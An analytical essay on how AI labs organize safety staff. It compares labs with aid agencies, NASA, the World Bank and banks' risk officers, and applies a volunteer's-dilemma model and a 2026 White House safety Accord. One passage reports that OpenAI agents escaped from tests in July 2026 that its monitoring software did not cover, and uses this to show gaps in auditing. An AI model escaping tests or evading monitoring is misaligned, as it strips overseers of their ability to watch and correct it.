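In early December the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

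The timetable sets dates for starting the work, but Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to complete their assessments. A company could also hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to use. Still, the dates can be used to check whether the companies have taken the first steps.

The companies would choose the people who provide the main checks on them. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to soften criticism, as did the World Bank specialists who depended on invitations from project leaders. A strong board committee could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and reading the full findings before management does, but the Accord requires neither.

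Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to the same report. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but had named no members. A company that misses a deadline therefore risks mainly embarrassment, though one that falsely told investors it had complied could be liable under other laws. The signatories accepted that turning the commitments into law might eventually make sense.

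Amodei sees the Accord as a step towards embedded evaluators throughout the industry. But its terms do not give auditors the employee-like access he recommends, and their task is to check whether a company's controls work as intended. OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover the tests from which its agents escaped in July 2026. An auditor could have confirmed that the software worked well wherever OpenAI used it and still missed this gap, unless her contract also allowed her to look for unmonitored activities.

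## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Some of the reorganizations moved a whole team to a new boss, and others left a mission with hardly any specialists. In the table, "not known" means nobody has published the evidence.

| Case | What moved, and where | What remained at the centre | Capacity | Accountability | Independent voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality in aid agencies | Gender work, to programme staff in general | Usually a small unit or part-time focal points | Fell in at least eight agencies | Weak almost everywhere | Mostly not known; weak for UNDP's focal points |
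| Oxfam GB | Gender work, to programme staff in general | A policy, but no separate unit | Not known | Weak; left to individual staff | Not known |
| Britain's Sustainable Development Commission | Advice and review, to government departments | Defra, the Cabinet Office and a committee of MPs | Fell at the centre; some departments had their own units | Mixed | Fell |
| World Bank safeguards | Checks on most lower-risk projects, to the departments running them | Regional advisors, a compliance unit and the Inspection Panel | Too little for supervision | Weak for lower-risk projects | Stronger for the riskiest loans, weak elsewhere |
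| NASA before Columbia | Safety work, to programmes and centres | A headquarters office without direct authority | Too little | Unclear for the shuttle as a whole | Weak |
| Microsoft security, 2014 | The central security team, to the cloud division | The same team, inside that division | Fell by an unknown amount | Not known until the reforms of 2024 | Probably fell |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Ethics work, to product teams | The Office of Responsible AI | Not known | Not known | Weak even before the closure |
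| Meta's Responsible AI team | Specialists, mostly to the generative AI division | None known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI, 2024–2026 | Work of three closed teams, to other teams; safety staff, to research | A head of safety within research, and a board committee | Fell in 2024; not known since July 2026 | Unclear in May 2026; new escalation rules since | Not known |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | About 90 responsibility staff, to global affairs | The group itself, in its new division | Headcount kept at first; access to models not known | Not known | Further from deadlines, closer to lobbying |
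| xAI | Safety, to everyone | "Risk owners" whose names are not public | Reportedly two or three safety staff for most of 2025 | Internal only | Not known |

### Patterns and exceptions

The number of specialists fell in most of the cases where anyone counted them. Britain's aid ministry is the clearest exception. It recruited many more advisers, but still no one was responsible for its gender work.

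The most common complaint is that no one was responsible. It came up at UNDP, in Britain's environmental policy, in NASA's shuttle programme and in OpenAI's handling of the agents' message board.

Distributing a mission did the least harm where results were quick and easy to measure, as with emissions from British government offices. It caused problems in work that crossed departments or took years to go wrong, such as the World Bank's supervision of projects it had approved.

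Specialists also had little influence when their funding came from the people they were checking, as it did at NASA and often at the World Bank. But a separate reporting line did not guarantee a good decision, as the Bank found with the Uganda road.

Separate units have failed too, including the women's bureaux and OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its safety staff were part of the research department, which counts against the view that safety staff must sit outside it.

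The cases differ most in whether the specialists stayed together. Most aid agencies spread gender work among people with other jobs, and xAI's approach to safety is similar. OpenAI and Google mostly moved their specialists in groups. The gender evaluations are therefore more relevant to xAI, while the NASA and World Bank cases are more relevant to OpenAI and Google. At NASA and the World Bank, the specialists kept their jobs, and the question was who controlled their funding and access.

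### Why ten witnesses can be worse than one

Suppose ten engineers at Tarnbrook, the invented company, have all noticed that the new model can break into hospital computers. Safety is everyone's job, so any of them could raise the alarm, and each can hope a colleague will.

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modeled this kind of situation as a game. He built on the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968, when they studied why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. In the game, a person who speaks up loses *c*, perhaps through a quarrel with her manager. If nobody speaks, each person loses *b*, which is larger than *c*. One speaker is enough to prevent that loss for everyone, and all *n* people must decide without knowing what the others will do.

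A person who is alone simply compares the two costs. She speaks, because *c* is smaller than *b*.

With two or more people, suppose that each stays silent with probability *q*. Speaking costs *c* for certain. Silence costs *b*, but only if the other *n* − 1 people are silent too, so its expected cost is *b* × *q*^(*n*−1). If speaking were the cheaper choice, everyone would speak, and then any one of them could safely keep quiet. If silence were cheaper, everyone would keep quiet, and then any one of them would do better to speak. The behaviour is stable only when the two costs are equal:

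*c* = *b* × *q*^(*n*−1), and therefore *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The chance that nobody speaks is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times:

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1))

If speaking up costs a fifth as much as the loss it prevents, the formulas give these results:

| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
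| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

A larger group has more potential speakers, but each is so much less willing to speak that the group is more likely to stay silent. The chance of silence rises sharply from two people to ten but only slightly from ten to 100, because it never exceeds *c*/*b*. Reducing what a speaker stands to lose helps more than shrinking a large group. If protection from retaliation halved *c*, the chance that all ten engineers stay silent would drop from 17 to about 8 percent.

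The game also has stable outcomes in which exactly one person speaks. These are the efficient ones, since the group avoids the loss and only one person bears the burden of speaking. The group's difficulty is deciding who speaks. A job description can assign that role, which is the simplest argument for a named owner.

In *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, Diekmann (1993) tested what happens when one person has to give up less than another to act. The equations make the absurd prediction that if three people see someone drowning and only one can swim, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in. Diekmann gave the game to 328 students in Mannheim and analysed the answers of the 301 who had understood it. Their answers showed the opposite pattern. When one player had to give up 10 points to act and the other 50, with 100 points at stake, 95 percent of those who had to give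 up 10 acted. Only 19 percent of those who had to give up 50 did, presumably because they expected the other player to step in.

A small advantage made little difference in a larger group. In groups of five, players who could act by giving up 40 points when the others had to give up 50 did so only 30 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent in groups where everyone had to give up the same number. An organization that wants one person to speak up should therefore make it much easier for her than for her colleagues. An extra line in a safety "champion's" job description may not make her feel very different from them.

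### Where the model fails in companies

In the game, each person loses more if nobody speaks than by speaking. But if Tarnbrook's model shuts down a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients. An engineer who weighs only her own interests may have more to lose from annoying her manager than from the shutdown, and then she will stay silent even if she is the only one who knows about the problem. Making her the named owner changes this only if she would also have to answer for her silence.

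One person's objection is also often not enough to change a decision. Columbia's engineers asked for images of the wing, and the shuttle's managers turned them down. When managers are reluctant to listen, ten people making the same complaint may achieve more than one person would, an advantage of large groups that the formula leaves out.

Colleagues can also talk to each other. Diekmann found that the game had a definite rational answer only when the players could communicate freely, and engineers who share an office can agree on who will write the email. Agreeing is harder when the witnesses work on different teams and are unsure what they may tell each other.

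Experiments give the formula mixed support. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups more often had at least one volunteer, the opposite of the prediction. Their explanation is that people do not calculate exactly, and a little randomness in a big group is enough to produce a volunteer. *Yes, I’ll do it*, an experiment with groups of three to about 100, found no consistent effect of group size on individual decisions.

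The most realistic test is even less favourable to the theory. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. They then asked for a volunteer to rate 30 more. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone on it received a €0.90 bonus. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had three, 30 or 300 members. At those rates, a team of 30 is practically certain to have a volunteer. Team size mattered only when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the money.

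This is good news for companies whose engineers care about safety. However, these workers gave up only a few minutes of their time, and nobody would resent them for it, whereas colleagues might resent someone who reports their mistake before a launch. *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (Maryland Smith Research, 2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company. People were less willing to raise a problem when they thought colleagues also knew about it. Experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults gave the same result, which held after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would do any good. The research measured each person's willingness to speak up, so someone may still have reported the problems.

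The 17 percent figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. Better evidence supports the narrower claim that people often feel less obliged to speak up when others could, particularly if speaking up is unpleasant.

### Learning of a problem sooner

The game starts when everyone already knows about the danger, so it leaves out the main advantage of distribution, which is that people across the organization can report dangers that a specialist in a separate unit may not hear about.

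The same numbers show roughly how much this matters. Suppose that Tarnbrook's ten engineers notice every serious flaw but, as in the table, none of them speaks up about 17 percent of the flaws. A specialist outside the team reports every flaw she learns of in time. She reports more flaws than the engineers only if she learns of more than 83 percent of them in time, and she may well not if she first sees each model two weeks before release.

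Studies of American bank supervision show that it can help a good deal to have supervisors near the banks they oversee. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that after a regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time. In *The effects of regulatory office closures on bank behavior*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found that such banks later had larger loan losses and failed more often in the crisis of 2008–09. Supervisors who work near a bank may become too friendly with it, but Gopalan and colleagues concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweighed the conflicts of interest.

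Those supervisors worked close to the banks, but a regulator employed them. The embedded assessors now starting work at AI companies are in a similar position, but a specialist who reports to a product manager is not. The banking studies are therefore evidence for putting safety staff near the work, but not for the change of boss that often comes with it.

Closeness can also give specialists authority. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) observed two professions that had formal authority to enforce safety rules in the same university laboratories. One kept its routine chores and so dealt with researchers all the time, and they came to follow its advice willingly. The other outsourced the chores and saw researchers mostly at annual inspections and training sessions. The researchers complained to management, and Huising reports that this group eventually lost control of the work. A central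 safety team that appears only for the final review may lose its influence in the same way.

### Naming an owner in 708 workplaces

Nearly all the evaluators in the older cases studied organizations that had already distributed a mission, without a comparison group. The best large test of making someone responsible for a mission comes from another field, efforts to bring women and black Americans into management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) covers 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002.

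Large American employers must report to the federal government each year how many women and minority workers they employ in each broad type of job. Kalev and colleagues drew a random sample of workplaces from these records and asked a personnel manager at each one which of seven diversity programmes it had adopted and when. They then compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme. This removes the effect of lasting differences between employers, such as one company having always been keener on equality than another. They also allowed for national trends, lawsuits, changes in size and the supply of workers.

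The results below show how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme. A dash means no statistically clear change.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
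| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Assessing managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |

The programmes in the top three rows make a particular person or group responsible for progress. Only committees and full-time staff helped all three groups. Training, the most popular programme after affirmative action plans, had no clear effect on two of the groups and was associated with a decline for the third. Kalev and colleagues had expected something like this, arguing that goals tend to drift away from daily practice where diversity is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility".

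The changes were small in absolute terms. At the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4 to 1.8 percent, and the share who were white women from 23 to about 26 percent.

The success of committees complicates the case for a separate unit. Their members came from different departments and levels, so responsibility was partly distributed. But the committee had to monitor progress, and its members could take its decisions back to their own departments. In later work, Kim, Kalev and Dobbin argue that task forces succeed because they engage managers in finding solutions, while weaker programmes treat managers as the source of the problem. This is close to what advocates of mainstreaming had hoped for, except that a task force also includes a group that must follow up.

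Evaluators urged aid agencies to assess managers on the mission, and Microsoft has adopted this remedy for security, but it may not work well by itself. In the 708 workplaces, assessing managers on diversity had mixed effects alone and worked better, at least for white women, where someone was also responsible for diversity. Microsoft both assesses managers on security and has someone responsible for it, while most aid agencies did neither.

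Outside checks also made a difference. Signing a government contract gave employers legal duties to promote equality but did not by itself bring more women or black people into management. When federal officials reviewed an employer's compliance, the odds of being in management rose by about 8 percent for white women and for black men.

Employers in the study chose their own programmes, and one that appointed diversity staff may have recently become more determined to change in other ways. Kalev and colleagues tested for unrecorded events in the two or three years before a programme began, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted it. The results held, but neither test can rule out the problem entirely. The government's figures also group all managers together, so the gains may have been confined to the lowest ranks of management.

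The study's most important limit for the question of distribution is that employers rarely ended a programme. It therefore shows what happened after employers gave someone responsibility but provides almost no evidence about the effects of taking it away. An organization might keep some of its gains after closing a unit, because the habits and rules are already in place.

### Chief risk officers

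Banks resemble AI labs more than diversity programmes do, because a bank's risk staff try to prevent rare and very large losses. The evidence from banks shows that an organization can put someone in charge of risk and gain nothing.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large American banking groups on the strength and independence of their risk management. Groups with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on their worst days. This pattern could arise because cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire stronger risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that this could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the effect of risk management is difficult to separate from the effect of a bank's caution.

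The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 offered a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that the officer increased it. The finding on officers is less secure because, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues later explained, too few banks had assets near $50 billion for a second method, which compares banks just above and just below the threshold.

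The reason a bank sets up a risk committee may matter more than the committee itself. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* also reports that risk did not fall at banks that were legally required to set one up. Banks that had done so voluntarily took less risk, especially if the committee's members were experts, but this may again be because cautious banks were the ones that volunteered.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, suggest how appointing a risk officer could increase risk. After banks appointed chief risk officers, their holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply. The officers wanted to maximize returns for a given level of risk, which made derivatives attractive to them. Trading managers may also have policed themselves less. In an account published by the University of Toronto, Pernell suggests that the new post led other managers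 to think somebody else was already handling risk, just as colleagues of Sweden's gender focal points concluded that somebody else was handling gender.

The White House Accord requires each AI company to have an internal safety team by December 31. The banks' experience suggests that a team's existence will matter much less than its expertise, powers and aims, or whether the company wanted it in the first place.

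### How far the comparison reaches AI labs

Much of the older evidence comes from organizations in trouble. The most detailed investigations followed the loss of two shuttles, the theft of a key and the abuse of children in Uganda. A company that distributed its safety work and had no accidents would probably never have been investigated, so the record may make distribution look worse than it is. This bias is smaller in the World Bank's random sample of 252 projects and in the gender evaluations, most of which were routine, but those sources were also critical.

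The other weakness is the lack of comparison groups. The older cases can show how a mission fades and which warning signs to look for, but not how likely it is to fade at a particular lab.

Promoting gender equality also differs from preventing a hazard. An aid agency that considers women in half of its projects still does some good, but a lab that tests half of its models to see whether they could help someone make biological weapons may prevent nothing if the dangerous model is in the other half. The gender evidence is therefore more worrying when applied to labs, where a partial loss of the mission that an aid agency could tolerate might be a disaster.

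Safety hazards attract attention more easily than neglect of a gender policy. A road engineer at an aid agency could ignore the policy for his whole career without seeing any consequences, whereas the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to write new rules within weeks. It is also more reasonable to make safety everyone's job when the engineers who build AI models already understand them and many care about safety, while aid agencies were asking economists and engineers to learn an unfamiliar subject.

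The cases also differ in the number of decisions. An aid agency makes thousands of ordinary choices that affect women, too many for a central unit to review. A lab makes only a handful of decisions each year to train or release a major model, and a small independent team can examine every one. The original argument for distribution hardly applies to those decisions, but it applies much better to product safeguards and to the many internal tests and agents that nobody at the centre can watch.

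Labs also move much faster. UNDP's retreat from gender work took most of a decade, but OpenAI closed three teams and changed its safety reporting lines in little more than two years. This makes the older cases a poorer guide, because a lab may replace an arrangement before anyone can judge it. Speed also makes some of the old problems worse, because safety staff have less time to win over new colleagues, and a specialist who hears about a model two weeks late may have missed the chance to test it.

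Competition strengthens the case for an independent voice. UNDP had no rival trying to finish its projects first, so an official who insisted on a gender analysis risked little. A safety researcher who delays a flagship model may lose her company customers and its lead over a competitor, so in Diekmann's terms her *c* is much higher. NASA is the closest older case, and pressure to meet a space station deadline distorted decisions there even without a competitor.

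Secrecy has a similar effect on accountability. Evaluators at the World Bank and the aid agencies could read project files and interview staff but still struggled to establish results. Outsiders know much less about the labs, as the table of cases shows. A lab's security rules can also prevent its own teams from sharing findings with each other. But secrecy hides successes as well as failures, so some of the labs' arrangements may be working better than outsiders can tell.

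OpenAI and Google have moved safety staff in opposite directions, unintentionally creating a rough comparison, though the companies differ in too many ways for a clean test. If both published how much access their testers had to each new model and how often managers overruled the testers, outsiders would have better evidence on where to place safety staff than aid evaluators gathered in twenty years.
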